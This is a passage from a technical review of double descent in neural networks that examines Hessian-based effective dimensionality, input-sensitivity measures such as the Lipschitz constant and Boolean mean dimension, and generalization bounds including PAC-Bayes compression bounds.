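Maddox and colleagues also tested a linear model with 200 training examples and 20 informative features, adding more and more features of pure noise. Their plots show the effective dimensionality of the Hessian rising and falling with test error, which is hard to reconcile with their definition of effective dimensionality.

In linear regression, the non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian are the squared singular values of the data matrix, up to a constant factor. Adding a feature can raise these eigenvalues but never lower them, so the effective dimensionality cannot fall for a fixed z. With a single training example whose features all equal 1, the only non-zero eigenvalue is the number of features. If z = 1, the effective dimensionality is then 1/2 with one feature, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three.

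The published curve must therefore come from a different constant, scaling or matrix. For example, applying the same sum to the inverse Hessian would give a peak at the threshold, because the smallest eigenvalues become the largest when inverted.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* attributes the supposed fall in effective dimensionality to the signal spreading over more parameters, so that the data determine each one less strongly. This is true of individual parameters, but effective dimensionality is meant to count the directions that the data determine, and their number stays close to n, the number of examples. This objection does not apply to deep networks, where training changes the features and the eigenvalues can fall.

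### The constant, the scale of the parameters and the cost

The choice of z can change the ranking of two models. A model with a single non-zero eigenvalue of 100 has a lower effective dimensionality than one with three eigenvalues of 1 when z = 1 (0.99 against 1.50), but a higher one when z = 10 (0.91 against 0.27). Summing the loss instead of averaging it can also matter, because on CIFAR-100 this multiplies every eigenvalue by 50,000. Maddox and colleagues found that changing z made no qualitative difference in a small Bayesian example, but recomputing the ResNet curve with several values of z would be a more relevant check.

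The best-known objection to flatness, from *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), is that changing how the parameters describe a function can make a solution much sharper or flatter without changing any prediction. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and is trained with squared loss on one example with input 1 and label 1. Both a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 fit it perfectly and give the same function, but the only non-zero eigenvalue is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. Effective dimensionality changes less, from 0.67 to 0.99 with z = 1, because one direction can never count for more than one.

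Maddox and colleagues accept this and compare only networks with the same kind of parametrization. Other researchers have tried to remove the problem, most recently in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), which measures the size of a parameter change by how much it changes the model's output distribution. Removing the problem may not be enough. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), measures that correct for the scale of the parameters still did not correlate well with generalization, but correlated with training settings such as the learning rate.

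Flatness is also an unreliable guide to generalization when the amount of data changes. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), networks trained on small datasets ended in larger, flatter regions than networks trained on more data, but generalized far worse. A small dataset constrains the parameters only weakly, so a low effective dimensionality may only mean that the network had little data to learn from. Experiments on double descent across widths avoid this problem by keeping the data fixed.

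Computing the Hessian's eigenvalues is becoming more practical for large models. The full Hessian of the standard CNN used by Nakkiran and colleagues would have about 2.4 trillion entries. The Lanczos method, which Maddox and colleagues used, avoids storing the full matrix by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector, and finds the largest eigenvalues first. *HessFormer* (2025) applied a version of this method to a 70-billion-parameter language model, but numerical errors limited it to about 10 steps. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) estimated the distribution of eigenvalues for models of up to 100 billion parameters. It also showed that a popular approximation, which ignores the curvature between different blocks of parameters, can give errors as large as the quantity being estimated.

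### A bound that peaks at the threshold

Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, derived a more direct link between the Hessian and test loss. They consider what happens when one new example joins the training set. The parameters shift to fit it, and they shift further in directions of low curvature, where the other examples offer less resistance. Averaged over new examples, this gives

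test loss ≈ loss on an example after adding it to the training set + 1/(n + 1) × the average of gᵀH⁻¹g,

where H is the Hessian and g is the gradient of the loss on the new example before the shift. For a network that fits its data, the first term is close to the training loss, so the second is approximately the generalization gap. It is not a complexity measure in Jiang and colleagues' sense, because calculating g requires new labelled examples.

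Small eigenvalues add almost nothing to effective dimensionality, but they can dominate gᵀH⁻¹g. With eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01 and a gradient of 1 in each direction, the contributions to this term are 0.01, 1 and 100. As in linear regression, fitting one more label along a direction with barely any curvature requires a very large move.

From this formula, Singh and colleagues derive a lower bound on test loss that grows as the smallest non-zero eigenvalue shrinks. For squared loss and one output, the second part of the bound is proportional to

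1/(√n − c√p)²,

where p is the number of parameters and c is a constant. If c = 1, n = 10,000 and the other factors stay fixed, this part is 100 times as large with 9,025 parameters as with 2,500, and 400 times as large as with 40,000. It has a single peak, like the gap.

The bound is stronger evidence for the peak than for either descent. The proof assumes that the remaining training errors no longer contribute to the curvature, which is reasonable near and past the threshold but less so for networks too small to fit their data. Past the threshold, the bound falls, but test loss need not fall with it because it is only a lower bound.

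In their experiments, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue did drop towards zero around the network size at which test loss peaked. They trained two- and three-layer networks on a small one-dimensional version of MNIST for 5,000 epochs, with five seeds. They could only use small networks because they computed every Hessian exactly, which takes computation that grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

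With n training examples and K classes, test loss peaks near p = Kn parameters under squared loss but near p = n under cross-entropy. For 4,000 examples and ten classes, the peaks are at about 40,000 and 4,000 parameters. In the cross-entropy runs, which lasted 40,000 epochs, all the eigenvalues fell towards zero at the peak as the networks came to assign probability close to 1 to every training label. The loss surface was therefore flattest where test loss was highest, and effective dimensionality with a fixed constant would have dipped there instead of peaking.

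This is the reverse of what Maddox and colleagues found, also with cross-entropy. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) likewise reports that the largest and smallest non-zero eigenvalues both peak near the threshold. Some of the disagreement probably arises because Maddox and colleagues trained for only 200 epochs and used weight decay, which discourages extreme confidence. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue is also hard to measure, because any numerical method needs a cutoff below which values count as zero. Whatever the cause, the Hessian does not behave the same way at the threshold under every training recipe.

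### Regularization against sharpness

Hu and Hodgkinson (2026), in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, study only linear models past the threshold, where test error equals the gap. They use a criterion that Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2023), in *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models*, developed for comparing models that fit their data exactly. Lower values are better. For the minimum-norm solution,

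criterion = log(squared norm) + (1/n) × log(product of the non-zero eigenvalues) − log n.

The first term measures regularization and the second measures sharpness. As the number of features grows, the norm falls and sharpness rises. Hu and Hodgkinson used random Fourier features, scaled to keep the sum of the eigenvalues constant. More features make the eigenvalues more equal, which raises their product.

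On all eight datasets, the rank correlation between sharpness and the number of features was 1.00. The larger models were sharper yet usually had lower test error, so flatness cannot explain the second descent in this setting. The criterion still fell because the drop in the norm outweighed the rise in sharpness.

The rank correlation between the criterion and test error was at least 0.98 on seven datasets and about 0.80 on the eighth. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because any quantity that falls steadily with size, such as the norm alone, would score almost perfectly when test error also falls steadily. A comparison with polynomial features is more informative because their test error need not fall again. With these features, the criterion stopped falling steadily and varied with test error.

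The pattern changes with the rule for choosing among exact fits. If the rule minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which favours solutions with many zeros, both terms fall as the model grows. The sharpness term here includes a volume that the minimum-norm version lacks, so the two versions are not strictly comparable. If the rule minimizes the sum of the cubed absolute values, the criterion is defined only up to 3n features, too few to follow the second descent very far.

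## Smoothness and sensitivity of the learned function

Input sensitivity is how much a network's outputs change when an image changes slightly. Unlike the parameter norm or the curvature of the loss, it depends only on the learned function. It also fits the usual picture of overfitting, in which a curve passes through every noisy point and swings wildly in between.

### Why a tight fit is a rough one

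Suppose the correct label is +1 everywhere and a model has to fit training points at x = 0, 0.1 and 0.2, but the middle one is mislabelled −1. A quadratic has just enough coefficients to fit all three points, and the only one that does is 200x² − 40x + 1. At x = 1 it predicts 161 instead of 1, and its slope there is 360. A more flexible model can make a narrow dip at 0.1 and stay close to 1 everywhere else.

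Even with the extra flexibility, any continuous curve through these points has to drop by 2 over a distance of 0.1, so its slope must reach a magnitude of at least 20 somewhere. A wide network can confine the steep part to the neighbourhood of the wrong label if training finds such a solution.

Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that, for a broad class of models, fitting the data smoothly requires overparameterization. Their theorem is consistent with a fall in sensitivity past the interpolation threshold, but it does not predict what happens in networks too narrow to fit their data.

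### Three measures

Let J(x) be the table of rates at which each output changes with each input, and let ‖J(x)‖ be the largest factor by which it stretches a small change in the input. The outputs here are logits, the scores for each class before the network turns them into probabilities. Then

empirical Lipschitz constant = √(average of ‖J(x)‖² over the training inputs).

The true Lipschitz constant is the learned function's steepest rate of change anywhere, and it is impractical to calculate for large networks. The empirical version cannot exceed it.

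Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, use almost the same quantity:

geometric complexity = average over the training inputs of the sum of the squared entries of J(x).

With one output, geometric complexity is the square of the empirical Lipschitz constant. With ten classes, it is between one and ten times that square, so the two measures should usually rise and fall together. In a linear model, J(x) is the coefficients, so geometric complexity is the squared parameter norm from the section on linear regression.

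Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues (2024), in *The twin peaks of learning neural networks*, measure how far the output depends on combinations of inputs. They feed the network random inputs whose entries are all +1 or −1, and calculate

Boolean mean dimension = (sum over inputs i of the average of Dᵢ²) / (variance of the output),

where Dᵢ is half the change in the output when input i flips from −1 to +1. The result is the average number of inputs that act together, weighted by how much each combination contributes to the variance. For the function s₁ + s₂ it is 1, because each input acts alone. For s₁ × s₂ it is 2, and for s₁ + s₂ × s₃, where half the variance comes from a pair, it is 1.5.

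These measures depend differently on the scale of the output. Doubling every logit does not change the predicted classes, but it doubles the Lipschitz constant and quadruples geometric complexity. The Boolean mean dimension of a single output does not change, because its numerator and the variance in its denominator grow by the same factor. Mean dimension is also 1 for every linear function, so in a linear regression on the raw inputs it would stay at 1 even if test error rose sharply at the interpolation threshold.

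The main experiments across width are these:

| Measure | Network and data | Label noise | Widths | Runs per width | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | CNN, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 1–64 | 3 | Near the threshold, width 14 |
| Lipschitz constant | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 1–64 | 5 | Near the threshold, width 5 |
| Lipschitz constant | CNN, CIFAR-100 | 0% | 1–64 | 3 | Near the threshold |
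| Geometric complexity | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | None mentioned | 1–128 | 3 | Falls after an assumed critical region |
| Boolean mean dimension | Random features, MNIST (odd or even) | 0% and 10% | Number of features varied | 20 | Near the threshold |
| Boolean mean dimension | One hidden layer, MNIST | 20% | Number of hidden units varied | 20 | Near the threshold |
| Boolean mean dimension | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 15% | 1–20 | 5 | Near the threshold |

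### The Lipschitz constant

In *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman trained CNNs and ResNets at every width from 1 to 64. They used SGD with momentum, without weight decay or batch normalization (a step that rescales the signals between layers). They trained the CNNs for 500 epochs and the ResNets for 4,000.

The CIFAR-10 thresholds are about 76,000 parameters for the CNNs and 69,000 for the ResNets, based on the published parameter counts. Two different designs therefore begin to fit the data at similar sizes, not far above the number of training images. Singh and colleagues found the peak in a similar place for small networks trained with cross-entropy.

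The empirical Lipschitz constant rose with width up to the threshold and then fell, including in transformers that classified CIFAR-10 images. Gamba and colleagues say the measure follows double descent and correlates strongly with test error. But by their description of the small networks, it matches the generalization gap better than it matches test error. As these networks grew, their training error fell and their Lipschitz constant rose, while their test error first fell and then rose.

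The CNNs provide better evidence for this than the ResNets, because 13 of the CNN widths lie below the threshold, compared with only four of the ResNet widths. Gamba and colleagues do not plot the gap itself, so the match is only in general shape.

A rise at small widths is expected. A network that gives the same output for every image has a Lipschitz constant of zero and misclassifies 90% of a balanced ten-class test set, so it has to become more sensitive to learn anything. Only some of the rise towards the threshold comes from fitting noise, and the measure does not distinguish useful sensitivity from harmful sensitivity.

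The Lipschitz constant and test error can also move in opposite directions within a single training run. The Lipschitz constant starts near zero and grows throughout training at every width, while the test error of a wide network falls, rises and falls again. Once training error is near zero, any further fall in test error also narrows the generalization gap, so both fall while the Lipschitz constant rises. One likely reason is that higher confidence keeps lowering the cross-entropy loss, so the logits, and the slopes with them, can keep growing after the predicted classes have settled. Comparisons across widths therefore need networks at similar stages of training, and dividing the slopes by the typical size of the logits would be a useful check.

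Slopes at the training points can also miss steep stretches between them. In the example with three points, a smooth dip could be level at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and still be very steep in between. To address this, Gamba and colleagues repeated the measurement on test images and on random noise far from any real image. Both versions also peaked at the threshold, as did an upper bound on the true Lipschitz constant, which they calculated by multiplying together the largest stretching factor of each layer's weights.

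They also offer a partial explanation of why sensitivity falls in wide networks. A small change in an image alters the signals that reach the first layer's units, and a small change in the first layer's weights could have had the same effect. This gives the inequality

average squared input slope ≤ (‖W₁‖²/m²) × average squared slope with respect to the parameters,

where ‖W₁‖ is the largest stretching factor of the first layer and m is the length of the shortest training input. If small changes in the parameters barely affect the outputs, small changes in the image cannot affect them much either, unless the first layer's weights are large or some inputs are close to zero. A related result for the loss connects input sensitivity to the Hessian measures of the previous section.

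The inequality makes it plausible that smoothness in the inputs and flatness in the parameters occur together, but it is only an upper bound, and it doesn't explain why training a wide network leads to small slopes. Gamba and colleagues suggest that wide networks fit the data quickly and so stay closer to their random starting weights, where the function is nearly constant. They support this with their finding that the relative distance from the starting weights peaked near the threshold in almost every layer.

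Their results for translation models are harder to interpret because for these they measured the slope of the loss instead of the slope of the outputs. For cross-entropy, the slope of the loss is the slope of the outputs multiplied by the prediction errors, which shrink as the model fits its training data. Some of the fall past the threshold would therefore happen even if the function became no smoother.

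### Does geometric complexity show double descent?

Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet18s for 100,000 steps, or about 250 epochs, and measured test loss and geometric complexity at the end. They report that geometric complexity, like test loss, follows a double descent curve as width increases. The Lipschitz constant would then behave differently from geometric complexity, which is surprising because their definitions are so similar.

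But they also report that plotting test loss against geometric complexity gives a U-shaped curve. If the two quantities rose and fell together, the plot would show a single rising line. On the left side of the U, however, test loss falls as geometric complexity increases. The networks on that side are probably the narrow ones in the first descent.

The earlier regression with missing features shows how this works, since geometric complexity there is the squared norm. As the model grew towards the threshold, its squared norm kept rising while its test error fell and then rose. The error is therefore U-shaped when plotted against the norm, although the norm has only one peak as the model grows.

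Geometric complexity most likely also has one main peak and rises with the gap during the first descent. "Double descent" would then loosely describe a curve that rises and falls around the same widths as test loss. The difference from the Boolean mean dimension is probably one of wording. This inference rests on the shape of a noisy plot, though. Dherin and colleagues drew the U by fitting a degree-six polynomial, which can bend several times, and geometric complexity could still dip slightly at the narrowest widths.

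The location of the peak is also uncertain. Dherin and colleagues took the critical region in their plot from Nakkiran and colleagues instead of finding the width at which their own networks reached zero training error. That width depends on the training recipe, so it may differ for their networks. Without training errors for the same networks, one can't calculate the gap or determine exactly how the peak relates to the threshold.

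In a separate experiment, Dherin and colleagues found that geometric complexity fell as they raised the share of mislabelled training images from zero to 25%. This seems to contradict the idea that fitting wrong labels makes a function rougher, probably because they measured each network at its highest test accuracy, which may have come before it had memorized many wrong labels. Networks trained on noisy labels also tend to be less confident, which makes their logits and slopes smaller.

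Dherin and colleagues instead attribute the fall to a regularizing effect of label noise. The theory they cite concerns noise added to the labels during training, but they mislabelled the images once, before training, so it does not obviously apply. Whatever the cause, the result provides little evidence about networks at the end of a long training run, which is when double descent experiments usually measure them.

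### Boolean mean dimension in theory

Demyanenko and colleagues calculated the Boolean mean dimension exactly for a large random-feature model. A linear rule assigns each input to one of two classes, without label noise. The model passes the inputs through fixed random weights and a smooth S-shaped function (tanh), and training adjusts only the final layer.

Part of the output of such a model is linear in the inputs and the rest is not. In the limit of many inputs, features and examples, their formula amounts to

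Boolean mean dimension = 1 + c × (variance from the non-linear part / total variance),

where c is a positive constant that depends on the S-shaped function. If the non-linear part consisted only of three-way interactions, for instance, c would be 2, and the measure would be 1.5 when that part supplied a quarter of the variance. Because the fraction cannot exceed one, the measure stays bounded at the threshold, unlike the parameter norm in unregularized linear regression.

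With little regularization, the measure and test error peaked at exactly the same number of features. The true rule is linear, so the measure would equal 1 for a perfect model. But a model with limited features cannot completely separate the linear and non-linear parts of those features, and the non-linear parts act like noise. Near the threshold, the model relies heavily on these non-linear parts to fit the last few training examples. This is a case of the misspecification that Nakkiran and colleagues had in mind, and it produces a peak even though all the labels are correct.

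With the best regularization strength chosen for each number of features, test error falls steadily as features are added, but the Boolean mean dimension still rises to a peak before falling towards 1, so it does not follow test error. It may follow the generalization gap, but Demyanenko and colleagues report only test error for this case.

Very strong regularization lowered the measure but made predictions worse, so a low score does not necessarily indicate a good model. When there are far more training examples than features, the theory also gives a smaller, secondary peak where the number of features equals the number of inputs. This peak comes from the random weights, not from fitting the labels, and it lies well below the interpolation threshold, so a peak in sensitivity does not always mark the threshold. Demyanenko and colleagues do not expect the secondary peak to be visible in realistic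 networks.

### Boolean mean dimension in trained networks

In the network experiments, the Boolean mean dimension peaked around the size at which training error reached zero, close to the peak in test error. It then fell towards a steady value as the number of features increased, and it fell faster when there was less label noise. Adding training examples moved the peak in mean dimension towards larger models, and stronger regularization flattened this peak.

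In the random-feature model trained on clean MNIST labels, the peak was easier to see in the measure than in test error. This suggests that someone with access only to a family of trained networks could use the measure to find which are near the threshold, since it needs neither training nor test images. A single value would be hard to interpret, though, because the steady value for large models depends on the task and model type.

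Inputs made of random +1s and −1s look nothing like handwritten digits, so sensitivity to them may not matter. Demyanenko and colleagues repeated the measurement with inputs from other random distributions and with real training images in which they changed one pixel at a time. Sensitivity still peaked at the same network width. They also counted how many randomly chosen pixels they had to flip in a correctly classified test image before the network misclassified it. Networks at the peak needed the fewest flips.

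A peak in the Lipschitz constant might only reflect larger logits in networks near the threshold. The Boolean mean dimension of a single output does not depend on the scale of that output, so its peak in the random-feature model must come from a change in the shape of the function. The argument is less exact for ten classes, where Demyanenko and colleagues average the measure over the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, which do not scale in proportion to the logits.

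### A common cause

The effective parameter counts discussed earlier are closely tied by definition to test error or the generalization gap. The three sensitivity measures use neither test labels nor a noise estimate, so their peaks are empirical findings about trained networks. These peaks could still be side effects of whatever raises test error.

In linear regression, for example, label noise makes both the squared norm and test error peak, and neither peak causes the other. Memorizing wrong labels with barely enough capacity could likewise make a neural network's learned function rough and its predictions bad.

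Demyanenko and colleagues also varied generalization while keeping width fixed at 1,000 hidden units. They trained each network first on completely random MNIST labels and then for 200 epochs on the correct ones. Longer training on random labels raised both test error and Boolean mean dimension, averaged over 15 runs. The association therefore does not depend on changing the width. It could still have a common cause, because traces of the memorized labels could remain in the weights and affect both quantities.

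Penalizing sensitivity directly is a better test of cause and effect. When Dherin and colleagues added geometric complexity to the training loss, stronger penalties reduced geometric complexity and raised test accuracy for an MNIST network and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that reducing sensitivity can help, but each experiment kept the network's size fixed, so it doesn't show that sensitivity explains why networks of different widths generalize differently. The random-feature theory also shows that reducing sensitivity past some point does harm.

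### Hidden representations under label noise

The sensitivity measures all seem to rise during the first descent, while a more recent measure falls as test error falls. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared the hidden features of networks with the same width and training data but different random starting weights.

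For each test image, they found its nearest neighbour according to one network's features and checked how close that neighbour ranked according to another's. Their measure, information imbalance, is

2 × (average rank) / (number of images).

It is near 0 if the networks treat the same images as similar and near 1 if the networks are unrelated. With the 2,000 images used, an average rank of 100 gives 0.1.

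Umar and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits and four-stage CNNs on all of CIFAR-10, with several levels of label noise and ten networks at each width. As width grew, the imbalance between last-hidden-layer features fell, rose and fell again. With label noise, the imbalance reached its first minimum at about the width where test error was lowest before its peak. On MNIST with clean labels, both curves had almost no peak.

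This matches the full shape of test error, including the first descent. It may be because a very narrow network can keep only a few aspects of each image, and different starting weights lead it to keep different ones. A somewhat wider network keeps enough for separate runs to agree. Closer to the threshold, runs probably begin to disagree again because they memorize wrong labels in different ways. This would also explain why the variance measured by Yang and colleagues rose from the start instead, since narrow networks can make similar predictions from different features.

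The imbalance matches the shape of the test error curve but not its height. In very wide networks it fell towards zero at every level of label noise, while test error stayed higher for the networks trained on noisier labels. The features of wide networks trained on clean and noisy labels also became almost interchangeable. The noise still affected the logits, which continued to differ between runs, and differed more when there was more noise. Göring and colleagues likewise traced the problem at the threshold to the output layer.

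Information imbalance does not meet Jiang and colleagues' definition of a complexity measure, because computing it requires several networks and held-out images, though not test labels. It would also be a poor indicator of the generalization gap at small widths, where it decreases while the gap usually grows.

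## Generalization bounds and code lengths

Low sensitivity often goes with good generalization, but the results in the previous section don't guarantee it. A generalization bound guarantees a limit on how far test error can exceed training error. Such a bound can show a second descent only if it depends on what the network learned, not just on the functions the network could represent. At least one bound of this kind has shown a second descent in an experiment.

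### What a bound guarantees

Suppose we choose a classifier before seeing any training data. Its error on n random examples is then a sample average, and the probability that its test error exceeds this average by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). This argument fails for a trained classifier because we choose it using the data, and among many candidates some will have low error on those examples by luck.

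The simplest repair is to require that none of the candidates is misleading. With M candidates, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than t is at most M times as large. Setting this chance to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[(log M + log(1/δ)) / 2n].

For large networks this bound is vacuous, meaning that it allows an error of 100% or more. If each of the roughly 1.56 million parameters in the standard CNN of Nakkiran and colleagues takes 32 bits, then with 50,000 training images the square root is about 18.6, so the bound allows a test error 1,860 percentage points above the training error.

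M grows with every added parameter, so the square-root term grows as the network widens. Training error falls at the same time, and the sum of the two can trace the textbook U-shaped curve. The sum cannot fall again past the interpolation threshold, because training error is already zero there.

Rademacher complexity, a subtler measure of a family of functions, is how well the family's best-fitting function can match random labels of +1 and −1, on average. Like the VC dimension, it cannot fall as the family grows. Once the family can reproduce any labelling of the training inputs, its Rademacher complexity stays at its maximum of 1.

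To fall past the threshold, a bound must include a property of the learned function or of the training run. *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity* (2024) uses geometric complexity, the average squared input slope from the previous section, and cites the double descent reported for this measure as a hint that it is connected to generalization. This suggests that the bound could also fall past the threshold, but its other terms may change with width too. Bounds based on the path of the parameters during training, which the next section covers, could fall for similar reasons.

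### A bound that ignores the model

In *Overfitting has a limitation*, Suzuki and Wang derive a bound on the generalization gap that depends only on the number of examples and the source of the data. The bound uses Rényi entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads over its possible outcomes. The entropy is zero if one outcome is certain and log N if N outcomes are equally likely.

The bound covers any deterministic training procedure that ignores the order of the examples. The trained model then depends only on how many times each possible example occurs in the training set. If the source produces few distinct examples, only a limited number of combinations of these counts are likely, so only a limited number of trained models are likely, however many the architecture could represent.

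With 1,000 equally likely data points and a million training examples, the formula limits the gap to about 25 percentage points with 97% probability. This limit doesn't depend on width, so it is the same for a network of width 1 and one of width 1,000. It caps the height of any peak in the gap, but it can't be used to predict whether there is a peak or at what width it occurs.

Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their framework cannot explain double descent even in principle, because the effect depends on details of the training procedure such as the number of epochs. The bound does help explain why random labels widen the gap, since replacing the correct labels with uniformly random ones from K classes adds log K to the entropy.

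Its practical use is limited, though. It doesn't yet cover stochastic gradient descent, and estimating the entropy of a real data source would take at least as much data as learning from it. If there were a million or more equally likely data points in the example above, the bound would be vacuous.

### From counting functions to counting bits

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") start from the same argument but treat the candidates unequally. The bound above divides the permitted risk of failure, δ, equally among M functions. One can instead give each function h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, as long as the weights sum to at most 1. The cost log(1/P(h)) then takes the place of log M:

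test error of h ≤ training error of h + √[(log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n].

The family can now be infinite. Adding functions to it does not weaken the guarantee for the functions already there if their weights stay the same.

A convenient way to set the weights is to fix a file format in advance and assign a weight of about 2^(−ℓ) to each function that takes ℓ bits to store. The natural log of 1/weight, which enters the bound, is then about 0.69ℓ, plus a small correction for marking where the file ends. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a network that compresses to 10,000 bits has a test error at most about 26 percentage points above its training error. At 40,000 bits, the maximum gap is about 53 points. The number of parameters before compression does not appear in the formula, so a wide network can have a better bound than a narrow one if it compresses to a smaller file.

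The full PAC-Bayes bound replaces the single function with a distribution Q over functions that fit the data about equally well. The complexity term becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and P, which measures how far Q departs from the weights chosen in advance. Spreading Q more widely can lower this divergence, which is how the short descriptions of flat solutions can be used in a guarantee about test error.

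In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) kept to single networks and focused on making the files small. They trained each network in a random subspace, where each parameter equals its random starting value plus a fixed random linear combination of d trainable numbers. They call d the intrinsic dimension. The starting values and coefficients can be rebuilt from the random seed, so the file only has to contain the d numbers. They then rounded each number to one of a few learned levels and gave the most common levels the shortest codes.

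Their best bound for CIFAR-10 with clean labels guarantees a test error of at most 58.2% with 95% confidence. It used an intrinsic dimension of 3,500 and seven levels, which takes about 10,000 bits at most. The previous best bound of this kind was about 90%. They also report a bound of 16.6%, for which they chose the weights using part of the training data, but they argue that this amounts to measuring error on held-out images and explains little. When they shuffled the labels, the networks that fit them no longer compressed well, and every bound was 100%. The compression bounds therefore distinguish networks trained on real labels from those trained on shuffled ones, which capacity bounds cannot do.

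### A compression bound that rises and falls

Lotfi and colleagues also looked for double descent in their bounds. They trained ResNet18s of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, fixed the intrinsic dimension at 35,000 and kept the best bound they found at each width. As the networks widened, the bound worsened and then improved, similarly to the test error of ordinary ResNet18s. They report seeing this consistently when the intrinsic dimension was fixed.

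They predict that the bound would get worse again at larger widths, based on a separate sweep of CNNs from width 4 to width 192 in which they chose the best intrinsic dimension for each network. Wider networks compressed by a larger factor, but their compressed size still grew slowly with width. The best bound was at width 16, where the network had slightly more parameters than there were training images. The bounds in this sweep got looser above that width, although *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* cites the 2022 paper as an example of bounds that get tighter as models grow.

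The cause of the ResNet18 bound's rise and fall is also unclear. Wilson's explanation is that networks in the second descent have similar training errors and the larger ones compress better. That may be right, but every width stores 35,000 numbers, so the file size can vary only through the levels and how often each one occurs. The training error of the compressed networks could account for much of the curve. Plotting training error and file size separately would show how much each contributes.

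The bound is also hard to compare with test error because it applies to networks that were trained inside the subspace and then rounded to lower precision, while the test errors come from ordinary training. The bound is probably very loose as well. If all seven levels were equally common, 35,000 numbers would take about 98,000 bits, which adds about 83 points in the simple formula above. Lotfi and colleagues used a tighter version, and fewer bits are needed when some levels are more common than others, but the bound is still loose enough that test error could follow a different pattern.

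A peak in an upper bound does not prove that test error has a peak, so Yu (2025), in *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage not Overfitting*, also proves a lower bound, for networks trained with a penalty on a version of the path norm. Both bounds fall, rise and fall again as width increases, and the height of the peak relative to the error on either side grows without limit as the sample size grows.

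In Yu's theory, the peak occurs because the required penalty grows stronger as the network approaches the threshold, which pulls the learned function away from the target. The networks do not overfit at the peak. Past the threshold, a different rule sets the penalty. Yu shows that no fixed penalty could both keep the theory's guarantees near the threshold and reach the low error of the widest networks, but this does not establish whether networks with a fixed penalty would show a peak. Yu does not claim that this mechanism applies to training without such a penalty.

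### Four parts of the test loss

Cheng and Spiegel consider the code length of the labels given the network's predictions, instead of the code length of the network itself. A label to which the model gave probability q takes −log q nats to encode (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and this number is also the label's cross-entropy loss. Universal compression is the problem of encoding data from a source when one knows only the family of sources it belongs to.

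Cheng and Spiegel prove that the excess test loss, which leaves out the part that no model could avoid, is at most the sum of four terms:

| Term | Meaning | As a nested family grows |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation and shift | Excess loss when training on the real data, minus excess loss when training on data from the closest member of the family | Can rise or fall, and can be negative |
| Minimax batch regret | The smallest worst-case excess loss that any prediction rule can ensure for data from the family | Can only rise |
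| Prior cost | How much worse a Bayesian average does than that in its own worst case | Can rise or fall |
| Single-model cost | The extra loss from using one best-fitting model instead of the Bayesian average, in the worst case | Can rise or fall |

They call the single-model cost the MLE-vs-Bayes gap. A Bayesian average combines the predictions of all the models in the family, weighting each model by its prior plausibility and by how well it fits the training data.

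In the proof, the approximation term accounts for the difference between the real source and the closest one in the family. The remaining excess loss is on data from a member of the family, so it cannot exceed the worst case over all members. For each member, this excess loss is that of the Bayesian average plus the extra loss from using a single model. The worst case of a sum is at most the sum of the worst cases, and the worst case for the Bayesian average is the batch regret plus the prior cost.

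Batch regret cannot fall as the family grows, because it is a worst case over the family. If the family contains only a fair coin, a forecaster who always says 50% has no regret. If it also contains a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, the forecaster has to hedge until the data show which coin it is.

Cheng and Spiegel use a histogram fitted to 64 points to compare the loss of a single model with that of a Bayesian average. The model divides an interval into bins, and each bin must predict a probability of 0.05, 0.5 or 0.95. A bin with many points almost always gets the right value, so averaging doesn't help. If a bin has one point and the true probability is 0.5, the best-fitting value is 0.05 or 0.95, whichever matches the label, and its excess loss is about 0.83 nats. A Bayesian average that starts with equal weight on the three values predicts 0.77 or 0.23 instead, and its excess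 loss is 0.17 nats. In an empty bin, both predict 0.5, so their losses are equal.

As the number of bins grows, more of them contain only one or a few points, and the single-model cost rises. When there are far more bins than points, nearly all are empty and the cost falls. Batch regret keeps rising, because no rule can determine the right value for an empty bin.

A complexity term can therefore rise at every width while another term produces the peak. A measure with no peak cannot explain double descent, but it may still describe something that contributes to test loss. The fall in the single-model cost also depends on how the model behaves where the data do not constrain it. The histogram predicts 0.5 in empty bins by assumption, and if it predicted 0.05 instead, the cost would stay high.

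### Training on random labels

To test this on neural networks, Cheng and Spiegel trained five-layer CNNs on CIFAR-10 with 20% or 100% label noise. At each width they trained eight networks by SGD and ran eight sampling chains to approximate the Bayesian average. A chain resembles SGD, but each step adds a pull towards the prior and random noise, so the network keeps moving among plausible weight settings instead of settling on one. They discarded the first 100,000 steps of each chain, recorded its predicted probabilities ten times over the next 100,000, and averaged these across the chains.

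With 20% noise, averaging removed the pronounced peak in cross-entropy. This alone does not identify the source of the peak, because the approximation term could also be changing with width.

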